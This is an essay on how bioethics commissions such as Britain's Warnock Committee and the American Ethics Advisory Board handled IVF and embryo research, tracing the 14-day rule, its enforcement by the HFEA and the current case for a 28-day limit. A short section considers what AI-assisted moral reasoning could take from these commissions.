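# How bioethics commissions settled new moral questions, and what AI-assisted moral reasoning can take from them

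## What is a bioethics commission, and when is a moral question settled?

A bioethics commission is a group that a government, or another institution with public standing, asks for advice on moral questions raised by medicine and biology. Its members are usually a mix of doctors, scientists, lawyers, philosophers, clergy and lay people. They hear evidence, argue and write a report, but almost none of these commissions can make law. *What's the Use?* (Brian and Cook-Deegan, 2017) counts nine federal commissions in the United States between 1974 and 2017. Their subjects ranged from research ethics to genetic engineering and the definition of death.

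Most moral questions in medicine arise where some law or custom already applies, but nobody had written rules for the human embryo outside the body when the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in July 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory dish and then place the embryo in the womb. The philosopher Mary Warnock (1985) pointed out in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* that the embryo in the dish had no rights under the law of the time, and that Britain had an elaborate system for controlling research on live animals, even at embryonic stages, but none for human embryos. When the House of Lords (1984) debated the subject, Lord Winstanley, a doctor, observed that the law gave some protection to an embryo inside a woman and that Parliament now had to find some way to protect one outside.

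The gap was moral as well as legal. People who gave evidence to the British inquiry that Warnock chaired often began by asking when life begins, or whether the embryo is a person. Warnock thought neither question helped. Eggs and sperm are also alive and human, and asking whether an embryo is a person is asking how we ought to treat it, which was the question the inquiry had started with. The embryo in the dish raised both of the difficulties that the philosopher Martin Benjamin (1995) distinguished in *The Value of Consensus*. Some medical choices are so new that neither people's general outlook on life nor abstract principle gives them much guidance. Others immediately provoke firm but conflicting answers.

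### Five kinds of body

The simplest design is a committee of inquiry, which answers one set of questions and disbands. Norman Fowler, the British minister for health and social services, invited Warnock to chair the one on IVF (Graham 2021, *Mary Warnock*). The committee could only make recommendations. "We did not dictate, we advised," Warnock said. The government wrote its terms of reference, which kept it from considering abortion.

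A national commission created by statute can have more power, because the law can require the government to respond to its recommendations. In the United States, *Public Law 93-348* (1974) created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, best known for the Belmont Report on the principles of research ethics. The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare appointed its eleven members, exactly five of whom had to have done research on human subjects, and the members chose their own chair. The Secretary had 60 days to publish each recommendation for comment and another 180 to decide on it, and could reject it only by giving public reasons. The law also barred the Secretary from funding most research on living fetuses until the commission had reported on that subject.

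A standing council takes up topics as they come instead of answering a single question. The German one informs the public, encourages discussion and prepares opinions for the government and the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Its 26 members may not sit in either, according to the German Ethics Council's *The Ethics Council*. The government and the Bundestag each nominate half of them, and the Bundestag's president appoints them for four years. Politics still affects the membership. In 2024 the council had only 25 members because the Bundestag had voted down the AfD party's candidate, according to a German Ethics Council (2024) press release.

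Scientific academies also appoint panels. The Institute of Medicine, then part of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences, convened one to study ethics bodies themselves, and *Criteria for Success* (1995) gives the panel's findings on how to judge them. Nobody has a legal duty to answer such a panel, so its authority comes only from the academy's name, the members' reputations and the quality of the report.

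The last type is the citizens' jury, a small group chosen to resemble the population, which hears evidence, deliberates and reports a judgement. Larger versions are called citizens' assemblies. Ireland's parliament set one up in 2016, with a judge as chair and 99 members of the public whom a polling company recruited to mirror the electorate. Like the other bodies, it could only make recommendations. It proposed loosening the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters removed the ban in a referendum in 2018.

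### What governments want from them

Brian and Cook-Deegan argue that influencing policy is only one of several legitimate uses of a bioethics commission. The obvious use is to propose rules, and sometimes those proposals shape policy. The National Commission's reports, for example, became the framework of federal regulation for research on people.

A commission can help establish a consensus, sometimes by doing little more than writing down what most people already think. The Institute of Medicine saw a 1982 report on informed consent in this way; it was written by the President's Commission, the National Commission's successor. Building an agreement that did not exist before is much harder. A commission can also give policymakers time to think while tempers cool. The sociologist Bradford Gray (1995), in *Bioethics Commissions*, was more critical of this use, writing that a commission may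 substitute for action when politicians need to do something and cannot agree on what. Commissions can also educate. The President's Council on Bioethics, under George W. Bush, concentrated on setting out competing arguments well, and its members were wary of consensus for its own sake.

A commission can also give a politician cover. In 1994 a panel of the National Institutes of Health, the main U.S. funder of medical research, recommended that scientists be allowed, under certain conditions, to create human embryos for research. President Clinton rejected that recommendation within hours of the report's release, then adopted many of the panel's others. According to Brian and Cook-Deegan, the panel was useful to Clinton because he could take a more conservative position than it did on the most controversial point and still accept much of the rest. Some of its members may have felt that he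 had undermined their work.

Brian and Cook-Deegan conclude that no agreed criteria exist for evaluating bioethics commissions, and this doesn't worry them much. Their view seems right as a description of what commissions are for, but it is too generous as a way to tell good commissions from bad ones, because almost any outcome, even five years of inaction, serves one of the purposes on the list. It is easier to test the narrower question of whether the moral problem got an answer that people now live by.

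### Five tests of a settlement

Call such an answer a settlement: a working rule that many people accept even though they disagree with it. Five things can be checked.

- Adoption: a legislature, a regulator or a profession turns the answer into law or standard practice.
- Compliance: the people whom the rule binds actually follow it.
- Durability: the rule stays in force for a long time, and the authorities can revise it without the whole arrangement collapsing.
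- Acceptance by the losing side: people who wanted a different answer may go on arguing for it, but they treat the rule as legitimate, meaning that the way it was made gives them reason to go along with it.
- Quality of reasoning: the facts are right, the conclusions follow from the premises, and serious objections get an answer.

The Institute of Medicine used a similar set of tests, under the headings of intellectual integrity, sensitivity to democratic values and effectiveness. It warned that no scoring system would produce a verdict everyone accepts. That warning applies here too, because an answer can do very well on one test and badly on another.

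The standard example is *Defining Death*, the President's Commission's report of 1981, which recommended a statute that recognised death by the loss of all brain function as well as by the stopping of heart and lungs. Most U.S. states soon adopted the statute. Philosophers have attacked the argument for it ever since, and so did some of the people who worked on it. Gray surveyed former members and staff of the two commissions in 1993, and one of them said of this report that "staff dissent was largely suppressed". (Only 26 people replied, and Gray had worked for both commissions, so this is testimony from insiders and no more than that.)

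A report can also be well regarded and have little effect. Most of Gray's respondents thought the National Commission's report on research with people in mental institutions was sound, but the government never put its recommendations into regulations. The President's Commission's report on informed consent was praised for its analysis, but most respondents thought that doctors had carried on much as before. One said that "doctors don't take informed consent seriously" and that no amount of good writing would change it. Rules on consent existed well before that report, so the problem was compliance.

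It takes decades to judge whether a settlement will last. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990 after considering the Warnock Committee's report, according to the official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* (2008). The 1990 Act was still in place in amended form in 2022, and the regulator it created had outlived several proposals to abolish or merge it, according to Cave (2023) in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*. New York's settlement on surrogacy did not last. A state task force began deeply divided, but in 1988 it unanimously recommended that the law void surrogacy contracts. The legislature agreed, over the objections of civil libertarians and of couples who wanted to use surrogates. In 1995 the Institute of Medicine wrote that New York probably had a consensus, but that opinion could change. The question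 would have looked settled throughout the first 25 years, but in 2021 a new state law made paid surrogacy contracts enforceable.

Acceptance by the losing side is probably the hardest of the five to measure. Opponents may stop objecting because they accept the rule, because they are tired, or because they are waiting for a parliament more likely to change it.

### Settling a policy and finding a moral truth

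None of the five tests checks whether the answer is true. A committee drafting a rule is working out what the law should be among people who disagree, which is a different question from what an embryo is owed. Warnock explained the difference by noting that moral opinion in a country can be contradictory, but the law has to be one rule that binds everyone, including those who reject its ethical basis. Her committee recommended what became the 14-day rule, which forbids keeping a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days after fertilisation. A person can consent to that limit while believing it should be zero. Warnock expected some people to find the proposals too lax and others too strict, and hoped for something to which "everyone would be prepared to consent".

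The philosophers Peter Singer and Deane Wells argued in 1984 that ethics committees drift towards vague compromises, and that governments should appoint ethical experts who reason well, know the main moral theories and can learn the relevant facts. They thought that if argument has a role in ethics, skill at argument should matter. Warnock replied that such experts would still disagree with one another, and that nobody gives up a belief about birth or death because an expert has told them to. Her second point is strong, but it is about authority. Good reasoners might still get moral questions right more often than other people do, even if they couldn't settle those questions.

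Philosophers have mostly denied that agreement can itself be evidence that an answer is right. Benjamin starts from that view, but he thinks agreement can carry some moral weight under strict conditions. The group must be broadly composed, no faction may dominate it, it must consider every reasonable position, and nobody may be pressed into agreeing. If the group meets these conditions, dissenters must show what is wrong with its recommendation as a policy for people who disagree, though Benjamin does not ask them to change their minds about the underlying morality.

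Whether an answer passes the test of acceptance depends on who gets a voice. Laws that permitted slavery lasted for centuries, and courts enforced them, but they would have failed the test at once if anyone had asked the enslaved. So a question can be settled with the wrong answer. Embryos cannot be asked, so opponents of embryo research speak on their behalf, but whether embryos have interests that anyone could speak for is the point in dispute.

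Few people mistake a human committee's vote for a moral discovery, but the distinction may be harder to keep in mind with a machine. A system that answers any moral question at once, in good prose and with reasons, looks a lot like the moral expert that Warnock said does not exist. Even if its reasoning were excellent, the losing side would have had no part in the deliberation and would have no minister to hold to account. Warnock admitted that she had no satisfactory answer to people who asked why those particular individuals should sit on her committee, and the same people could ask why this model, trained by this company, should be used. Capture is also a danger. The Institute of Medicine warned that an interest group that gains control of a supposedly impartial body benefits because the public has lowered its guard, and the developer of an AI system has far more control over its output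 than any lobbyist had over a commission.

AI could do two different jobs here. As a mediator, a large language model (an AI system trained on text that can write, summarise and argue in ordinary language) might help a group of people deliberate, for instance by drafting statements that all of them could endorse. The group would still decide the answer, and the main thing to check would be whether those who lost the argument accept the result. The other job is to reason about the question directly and propose an answer, either as a single system or as an AI panel, in which several systems argue from different standpoints. The first thing to check would then be the quality of the reasoning, but a well-reasoned answer would still have to pass the other four tests.

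## Why did Britain settle IVF and embryo research when the United States did not?

The 14-day limit that Britain wrote into law in 1990 had an American precedent. In 1979, within a year of the first IVF birth, the Ethics Advisory Board, a panel that advised the U.S. Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, concluded that research on human embryos was ethically acceptable if scientists kept them no longer than 14 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) traces the rule to both that report and Britain's Warnock report. Britain created a regulator to enforce the limit and still has both. The American board soon lost its funding, and the United States has never had a national law on what scientists may do with an embryo, only rules on what federal money may pay for. The two bodies reached nearly the same conclusion, so its content can't explain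 why only Britain put it into law.

### The Warnock Committee, 1982 to 1984

Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, the scientist and the surgeon behind the first IVF birth, worked without money from the Medical Research Council, Britain's main public funder of medical research. The council rejected their 1971 application because it was unsure of the ethics, as the sociologist Sarah Franklin notes in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (2019). After the birth in 1978, the government took four years to appoint an inquiry. By then, people had been discussing regulation for at least a decade, according to *Infertility*, a chapter in a biography of Warnock.

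The committee had sixteen members, including doctors, lawyers, social workers, a professor of theology and one developmental biologist, Anne McLaren. Critics often accused Warnock of packing it with scientists and friends of the infertile. She replied, in BBVA OpenMind's *Ethics and Embryology*, that the committee's divisions of opinion matched the country's fairly well, judging by the evidence it took.

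Nearly 300 organisations and specialists made submissions to the committee, and the public sent another 695. Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, examined 97 organisational submissions on embryo research and counted 33 in favour, 36 against and 28 with no clear position. The letters were far more one-sided. On 9 November 1983 the committee spent a whole day on embryo research, starting with a one-page tally of its post. Franklin found that page in the committee's files. It listed 8 letters supporting IVF, 123 opposing IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objecting to experiments on embryos. People who write to committees are not a representative sample of the public, since contented people seldom write, but a committee that simply followed its post would have recommended a ban on embryo research.

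The majority adopted the view that an embryo's moral value is low at first and rises as it develops, so that research may be justified early on but not later. This view was rare even among the organisations, and Hammond-Browning found only one submission that put it clearly, from the Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis. Warnock, who chaired the committee, defended a limit on embryo research for the rest of her life, but she hadn't thought it morally necessary. In October 1983 the committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, wrote in a memo that Warnock personally could find no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage, but recognised that public feeling required controls and probably a cut-off point.

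*The Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology*, usually called the Warnock Report, came out in July 1984. It recommended giving the embryo "some protection in law", requiring a licence to handle one, making unauthorised use a crime, and banning the transfer to a woman of any embryo used for research. Its foreword, which a minister read out in the House of Lords debate on the report, acknowledged that moral feelings varied widely but said there "must be some barriers that are not to be crossed", because people generally wanted some principles to govern the new techniques.

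The report also printed three signed dissents, one on surrogacy and two on embryo research. In the first of those two, three members rejected all research that would stop an embryo from being implanted, because they thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it. In the second, four more members accepted research on embryos left over from treatment but opposed creating embryos for research, which the committee recommended allowing by nine to seven. It is hard to say whether the dissents made the report easier for the losing side to accept. The anti-abortion group LIFE thought the minority's objections were "woefully weak-kneed" and called the report's treatment of the pro-life case inadequate to the point of dishonesty.

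### Why 14 days?

A fertilised egg divides into a ball of cells, which by about the fifth day becomes a hollow sphere, the blastocyst, with a small clump of cells inside. In a pregnancy, the blastocyst starts to attach to the womb around the end of the first week and finishes by about the end of the second. Most of its cells form the placenta and the membranes. The fetus develops from a flat disc within the inner clump. At about 14 or 15 days, a faint line called the primitive streak appears at one end of that disc. The streak marks the axis of the future body, and cells move through it to form the layers from which the tissues grow.

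Until that point nobody can say how many individuals there will be. Usually one streak forms. If two form, the result is identical twins, and if none forms, there is no fetus. Croft remembered this argument about when individuality begins as the one that persuaded most of the committee.

The briefing papers had offered limits of 5 or 6 days (when implantation begins), 11 or 12 days (when it ends), or 14 days. The Home Office's Chief Inspector had suggested 20. The papers also warned that the usual cut-off points were somewhat arbitrary, because many were based on how long laboratories could keep an embryo alive, and a technical advance could remove the reason for them. In December 1983 the committee chose 14 days, which some members said scientists already regarded as reasonable.

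Warnock told Franklin and the embryologist Martin Johnson in 2008 that "the essential thing was to have a line", and it had to be one that people could count in days. A developmental stage would have been open to dispute, because another scientist might think a different stage more important, or a researcher might claim that a particular embryo was developing late. A line drawn at the start of life or personhood would have been even worse, since the committee had already agreed that when life begins was as much a matter of belief as of science. In an article for the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports fertility patients and embryo research, Warnock added that "everyone can count up to 14", whereas investigating each embryo's stage would take considerable expertise.

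Critics on both sides called the 14-day limit arbitrary. The humanists' submission on the report, which favored research, argued that a limit within what scientists could do would obstruct legitimate research without justification, while a limit beyond that would be irrelevant for now and possibly harmful later. The philosopher John Harris argued that if an embryo matters because of what it could become, it matters just as much before the primitive streak appears, since the streak only makes clear how many potential people there are. Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?* makes the related objection that twinning is an odd basis for a rule about research embryos, since none of them will develop into a person.

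Warnock conceded that the 14-day limit might have been a different number, "though not very greatly different", but said a workable law needed a fixed one. She also said the number was "not arbitrary in the sense that we drew it out of a hat", as quoted in *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (Cook, 2026), which reports on a proposal to double the limit to 28 days.

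This is a good reply to anyone who wanted 12 days or 17. A voting age is arbitrary in the same way, and few people think elections would be fairer if officials assessed each teenager's maturity. But the reply doesn't answer someone who thinks the limit should be zero days, and Harris seems to be correct that the primitive streak doesn't either. Croft, looking back, called the justification "a bit tortuous". Franklin goes further and argues that the settlement's weakest point is that the biology made a social agreement look like a scientific finding. In 2002 Warnock said she regretted the report's talk of "respect" for the embryo, according to Progress Educational Trust's *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK*. She thought it had meant only that nobody should use early embryos frivolously.

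The limit was also easy for scientists to accept. In 1984 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory beyond five or six days, so the limit did not prevent any experiment that was possible at the time. That probably helped it pass. It also makes the rule's first decades weak evidence that researchers will obey a limit when it prevents research they could otherwise do.

### From a heavy defeat to the 1990 Act

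The government published the report and asked for comments by the end of 1984. Hammond-Browning counted 49 critics and 35 supporters among the organisations that replied about embryo research. The Royal College of General Practitioners had dropped its earlier opposition and put its hopes in the proposed licensing body, while the Baptist Union and the Presbyterian Church in Ireland had moved from allowing research that would benefit the embryo concerned to allowing none. Hammond-Browning attributes all three changes to a better understanding of the science, but that can't be the full explanation, since the changes went in opposite directions.

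Opponents of embryo research acted before the government did. In February 1985 the Commons debated a bill from Enoch Powell, a veteran right-wing MP, that would have banned experiments on IVF embryos. MPs backed it by 238 votes to 66. But it was a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP without the government's support, and such bills get very little parliamentary time. The bill's opponents used up that time, at one point by talking at length about the date of a by-election in Wales, and the bill failed. If it had become law, Britain would have banned the research within about a year of the Warnock Report.

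Scientists and patients then organised. A campaign group called Progress began making the case for embryo research to MPs and the press in 1985, mainly by talking about infertility, miscarriage and inherited disease. Supporters began to call the embryo before 14 days a "pre-embryo", a word that opponents regarded as a trick. Warnock and McLaren lobbied almost constantly for six years. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority in 1985 without waiting for a statute. The authority, which had lay members, visited clinics and applied the committee's limits to anyone who agreed to be bound by them. When MPs voted on a regulator, they could look at one that had been running for five years.

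The sociologist Michael Mulkay, on whose history Hammond-Browning relies, attributes the turnaround to the scientists' united front and growing disunity among the religious groups. The Archbishop of York, for example, who had trained as a physiologist, spoke in favour of research. Timing also helped, because in April 1990, days before the decisive Commons vote, a London team reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested for inherited disease. MPs could now read about actual patients, whereas in 1985 the benefits of research had only been promised.

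Meanwhile, the government had drafted a bill that left the decision to Parliament, with two alternative clauses, one prohibiting embryo research and one allowing it under licence for a limited range of purposes. The parties let their members vote as they liked. The Lords voted to allow research by 234 to 80, and the Commons by 364 to 193. In an interview that BioEdge excerpted, Warnock later called the fixed number of days "the only reason it managed to get through Parliament". She was hardly a neutral witness, and a 14-day rule had also been an option in 1985, when it didn't help. The fixed number may well have been necessary, but something else must have changed the votes.

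### How licensing made the line checkable

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created an authority, the HFEA, which began licensing in 1991. Clinics need a licence from it to create embryos outside the body, and scientists need one for each research project. The authority may grant a research licence only if it is satisfied that the project needs human embryos and serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage. Doctors and scientists in the field may not chair the authority or make up a majority of its members. Keeping an embryo past the limit is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

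The Act forbids anyone to keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared, and treats the streak as having appeared by the end of the fourteenth day at the latest, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics explained in 2017. A laboratory must therefore stop earlier if it sees a streak earlier, but it can't continue past the fourteenth day even if the embryo is developing slowly.

An inspector can work out how long an embryo was cultured from the laboratory's records, which should show when the egg and sperm were put together and when the culture ended. The inspector doesn't have to settle what an embryo is, or even look at one. Warnock pointed out that the HFEA's duty of inspection includes making sure those records are unambiguous. The committee's model was the licensing system proposed for animal experiments. After the November 1983 meeting, Croft told the Home Office that members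 had a parallel system in mind.

Licensing also let people who objected to a new technique challenge a particular licence, or the HFEA's policy, without reopening the question of whether IVF should exist. Franklin quotes the political scientists Sheila Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler, who list contested techniques that the HFEA approved one after another following public consultation, without the uproar or deadlock that similar proposals met in Germany and the United States.

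### The American board and the 1994 panel

The United States also began by requiring a committee's approval. Under federal regulations from 1975, the health department could not fund any research on human IVF until an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. The department convened the board in 1978 to consider an application from Pierre Soupart, a scientist at Vanderbilt University who wanted to study whether IVF damaged embryos. The board held hearings around the country, and in May 1979 it approved such research in principle, provided that the research sought important information about the safety of IVF that researchers could not get otherwise, that donors consented, and that no embryo stayed in culture beyond 14 days, when implantation is normally complete.

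The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare never acted on the report. The law obliged the Secretary to answer the National Commission's recommendations, but not the board's. The board's money ran out in 1980, and no later administration appointed another. The regulation requiring a board's approval for IVF research remained in force, so the department could not fund any. Soupart died in 1981 without his grant. Federal funding of the field was blocked for over a decade without any official having to defend a decision to block it.

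Congress removed the requirement in 1993, and the National Institutes of Health convened its Human Embryo Research Panel to recommend what the agency should fund. Much like Warnock's committee, the panel declined to rest policy on a single theory of moral status and accepted research up to about 14 days and, in limited cases, the creation of embryos for research. President Clinton, whose party had just lost both houses of Congress, rejected that last recommendation within hours. It was also the most divisive proposal in Britain, where it became law even though seven of the sixteen members of Warnock's committee had opposed it.

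Clinton's statement left research on spare embryos eligible for funding until January 1996, when Congress attached the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, named after its two sponsors, to a spending bill. The amendment bars the health department from funding the creation of embryos for research, or any research that destroys embryos or exposes them to more than a very small risk. Clinton signed it, and Congress has renewed it every year since. Research on testing embryos for inherited disease had helped win the vote in London a few years earlier, but soon after the amendment passed, the National Institutes of Health cut its ties with Mark Hughes, a pioneer of such testing, because he had used its resources for that work.

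The amendment restricts only research that uses federal money. In most states, a private laboratory may create embryos, experiment on them and discard them without a license or inspection from any national authority. State laws vary widely. Louisiana has treated the IVF embryo as a "juridical person" since 1986 and forbids clinics to destroy viable ones. In 2004, Californians voted to spend $3 billion of public money on stem cell research, including work that destroys embryos. The President's Council on Bioethics later contributed many arguments on the subject, but no national rule resulted.

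American scientists have mostly kept to the 14-day limit anyway, out of caution and because of professional guidelines. In 2016 two teams, one in Cambridge and one at Rockefeller University in New York, announced that they had grown embryos for about that long, and both destroyed them at the limit. No federal law required the New York team to stop, which suggests that a statute was not the only way to get scientists to comply. But guidelines bind people who want the respect of their colleagues and the approval of journals, and they give citizens who object to the research nobody to complain to.

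### Private IVF and the Alabama ruling

IVF developed in the United States as a private business. The first American IVF baby was born in Virginia in December 1981, at a clinic without federal research money. Congress passed one law specific to the field, in 1992, which requires clinics to report their success rates to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Doctors and laboratories are also subject to state medical boards, general laboratory standards and their own professional societies. None of these bodies can set national rules on what may be done with an embryo.

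For decades this suited most patients well enough. On 16 February 2024, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos were children under an 1872 state law on the wrongful death of a minor. The case concerned embryos that a hospital patient had dropped after wandering into a fertility clinic's storage area. Several clinics in the state, including the University of Alabama at Birmingham's, stopped treating patients because staff could face ruinous lawsuits if an embryo failed to survive thawing. Within three weeks, the state legislature gave IVF providers and patients immunity for the loss of embryos, but it did not overturn the court's view that embryos are children under the 1872 law. The clinic at the centre of the case still decided to stop offering IVF.

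Nearly every politician in Washington declared support for IVF, but Congress still passed no legislation. In 2024 Senate Republicans twice blocked a Democratic bill to create a right to IVF, and Democrats blocked a Republican alternative. President Trump signed an order in February 2025 calling for wider access, and that October he announced cheaper fertility drugs and guidance for employers on offering fertility benefits. Between those dates, his administration laid off the small team that collected clinics' success rates. At the start of 2026, the federal government still did not license IVF or embryo research, and no federal law prevented another state's court from ruling as Alabama's had.

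IVF is popular and widely available in the United States, but its legal standing there is less secure than that of embryo research in Britain, even though embryo research is far less popular than IVF. The Warnock settlement protected IVF in Britain by covering it and embryo research in the same statute.

### Which explanation holds up?

Public health care is the weakest of the usual explanations. The National Health Service made the state a familiar overseer of medicine, but much of British IVF developed outside it. The Medical Research Council had refused to fund the research behind the first IVF birth, Edwards and Steptoe opened a private clinic afterwards, and many British patients have always paid for their own treatment. The HFEA licenses private clinics on the same terms as public ones. Public money mattered because the American government controlled research mainly through funding.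 When it declined to fund this work, it also gave up its chance to supervise it, whereas British law applied regardless of who paid.

Parliamentary government explains more, because it makes a national rule easier to reach. A British government with a majority can find time for a bill, keep its two options intact and get the result into law, and it can let a private member's bill die. In the United States, a president, a cabinet secretary, a Senate minority or the author of a spending clause can each block a policy, and even if one passed, the states would still make much of the law on medicine. But a parliamentary system doesn't guarantee speed, and it has little bearing on what the rule will be. Germany's parliament passed a law in 1990 that bans all destructive research on embryos. Canada's royal commission on reproductive technology reported in 1993 after very wide consultation, but Parliament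 didn't legislate until 2004, and in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down parts of the Act because they fell under provincial jurisdiction.

Abortion certainly shaped the American fight, but it does not fully explain the difference, because Britain fought over abortion too. Franklin describes a strong conservative movement that hoped to use the regulation of IVF to undo the Abortion Act of 1967. The 238 votes for Powell's bill show how much support that movement could find in the Commons. The Warnock Committee's terms of reference excluded abortion, and Hammond-Browning thinks it was fortunate that the committee did not rule on the embryo's moral status either. Ruling that the embryo had full moral status would have threatened the 1967 Act, and ruling that it had none before birth would have removed the reason for any time limit on abortion. Parliament, however, used the 1990 bill to vote on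 abortion as well, and MPs set the general limit at 24 weeks.

The important difference may be which institution decided abortion law in each country. In Britain it was Parliament, where MPs voted on abortion by conscience every few years and could treat embryos the same way. In the United States, the Supreme Court had taken the decision away from legislatures in 1973. Opponents who couldn't ban abortion instead targeted public funding for it, using a spending clause that Congress has renewed since 1976. The ban on funding embryo research uses the same device. It let members of Congress record their disapproval every year without saying what private laboratories and clinics should be allowed to do. Taking a position on that would have divided their supporters, many of whom wanted IVF.

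The remaining explanation is procedure. The commissions' own work is a poor explanation, because the American board and the American panel consulted widely, reasoned about as well as Warnock's committee and reached similar conclusions. The handling of the reports afterwards is a much more promising one. British ministers promised legislation and eventually put both options to a vote. In the meantime, a voluntary regulator showed that the limits were workable, and the six-year delay gave supporters time to change minds. The American delay was longer, from 1980 to 1994, but it did not help in the same way because the board was gone, no bill was coming and nobody was inspecting anything. Abortion politics probably explains why American officials were so keen to avoid a vote, and the American system allowed them to avoid one. Britain still came close to a ban in 1985, and a shortage of parliamentary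 time prevented it.

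## What happens to a settlement when the science moves?

For 25 years after Parliament adopted it, the 14-day rule barely restricted scientists, because nobody knew how to imitate implantation well in a dish. In 2016 the teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days without any maternal tissue. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reported in a November 2025 briefing that those embryos did not develop normally in every respect. It added that newer culture systems reportedly do better, and that scientists have kept monkey embryos alive to about day 27. The council's reviewers found no study that had taken a human embryo past day 14, even in countries where that might be legal.

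For about ten years the rule has ruled out experiments that some people want to do, and scientists appear to have obeyed it. This is much better evidence of compliance than the quiet decades before, but still a fairly easy test. Britain has only 18 licensed projects that use live human embryos, and everyone working on them has a licence to lose. Embryos are also scarce. British patients donated about 17,000 to research in 2004 but only 675 in 2019, perhaps partly because many scientists had switched to stem cells.

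### Scientists drop their own limit

The first body to give up the limit was a professional society, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many universities, funders and journals follow. Its 2016 edition prohibited growing embryos beyond 14 days. On 26 May 2021 the society removed this from its list of prohibited research. As Scientific American reported, it suggested that reviewers consider each proposal separately and in several stages. It did not set a longer limit. The Progress Educational Trust's *New embryo and stem cell research guidelines allow for possibility of extending* quotes the society's conditions that "broad public support" should come first and that local law must allow the work.

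This had no legal effect in Britain, but in the United States professional guidelines had been the main thing keeping private laboratories to the limit. Johnston, Baylis and Greely (2021), who disagree with one another about the ethics of embryo research, objected in *ISSCR*, a letter to *Nature*, that the society had dropped the prohibition without proposing a replacement. A commentary published by the Royal Society of Canada added that the stem cell society had no good reason to remove the rule before the public had discussed it, and that a fair discussion would consider shortening the limit as well as lengthening it.

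The critics seem right that the society should have waited for the discussion it wanted before lifting the ban. Waiting would have delayed little research, since hardly anyone was ready to grow embryos for longer.

### Why 28 days?

The HFEA took a different approach. It had proposed a general overhaul of the 1990 Act in 2023, and in October 2024 its scientific advisers agreed there was a case for going beyond 14 days. Most of them wanted a new fixed limit rather than none. They didn't recommend a number, but they mentioned 28 days most often. Fourteen members of the authority, nine of them lay people, made the decision the next month. The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024) record "a clear majority" for asking the government to change the law, with 28 days as the new maximum. Scientists would have to justify taking each project past day 14 and ask for the fewest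 days it needed.

The 28-day figure comes from a gap in what scientists can study. They can study embryos in culture before day 14, and from about day 28 they can use tissue from miscarriages and terminations, although it is hard to get. In between, the embryo forms the layers of cells from which its organs grow, and errors at that stage probably cause some miscarriages and birth defects. Supporters hope that research on those two weeks would help explain spina bifida and congenital heart disease, and make IVF safer and more successful.

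Some opponents question whether culturing embryos for longer would produce the expected benefits. Research on days 7 to 14 has barely begun, and an embryo in a dish may behave less and less like one in a womb as the days pass. A Nuffield Council on Bioethics workshop concluded in 2017 that there was no strong reason to expect rapid progress from longer culture. The scientific case may have improved since then, but the benefits have not been demonstrated.

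The 14-day limit was loosely tied to a fact about the embryo, the appearance of the primitive streak, whereas the proposed 28-day limit is tied to what researchers can obtain elsewhere. PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024) reports that Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, confirmed that Parliament would have to change or remove the law's reference to the streak. The biological argument for 14 days would not support the new limit, but Warnock's practical argument would, since an inspector can check a 28-day limit as easily as a 14-day one.

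### Was it ever a limit?

If authorities move a limit as soon as it prevents something, critics can object that it only ever described what scientists couldn't yet do. A familiar version of this objection is the slippery slope argument, in which a 14-day limit becomes 28 days and then something longer. The bioethicist Sarah Chan has answered that the 14-day rule can work as a fence, a place to stop and decide whether to go further. On that view, being willing to reconsider the limit is part of responsible policymaking.

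The charge overstates what happened in the past decade, when researchers did stop. It also leaves out the view of the Warnock Committee's majority, who weighed an embryo's growing value against the benefits of research. Someone who holds that view can consistently accept a later limit if the research has become more valuable. The committee had also taken the possibility of pain into account, so it matters that the HFEA's staff told its members that earlier concerns about sentience had been clarified.

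But none of this helps people who think that destroying any embryo is wrong and who accepted 14 days only so that there would be a rule. In their view, the only thing that has changed about a 15-day embryo since 1990 is that scientists now have a use for it. Pointing to the limit itself is a poor answer to them, because a limit can be moved any number of times. A better answer is that there is a reason to stop at 28 days, because tissue from another source becomes available then. This answer is only partial, since that tissue is scarce and scientists may one day cite the scarcity to ask for more time.

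### Asking the public first

Public opinion gave supporters of extension some encouragement. In 2017 YouGov asked 1,740 people in Britain about a limit of 28 days. Forty-eight per cent were in favour, 19 per cent preferred the existing limit, 10 per cent wanted no embryo research at all, and 23 per cent didn't know. In 2023 the Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a research programme, brought together 70 members of the public for 15 hours of sessions with scientists, ethicists and people who had been through IVF. Most supported extending or modifying the rule in some way if regulation was strict, BBC Science Focus reported, but they worried that this might lead to genetically engineered people. The Human Developmental Biology Initiative (2023) called the findings an initial snapshot. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who co-chaired the group overseeing the exercise, said there was not yet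 a mandate for change.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics began its review in early 2025 to get better evidence, with money from Wellcome, which had also funded the 2023 dialogue. Its *Reviewing the 14-day rule* describes four overlapping phases: a study of what the science might achieve, a study of the ethics, a public dialogue, and an appraisal of the policy options by a working group from several disciplines. The council appointed the group's members as individuals rather than as representatives of organisations. It promised to provide evidence on the options without campaigning for any of them.

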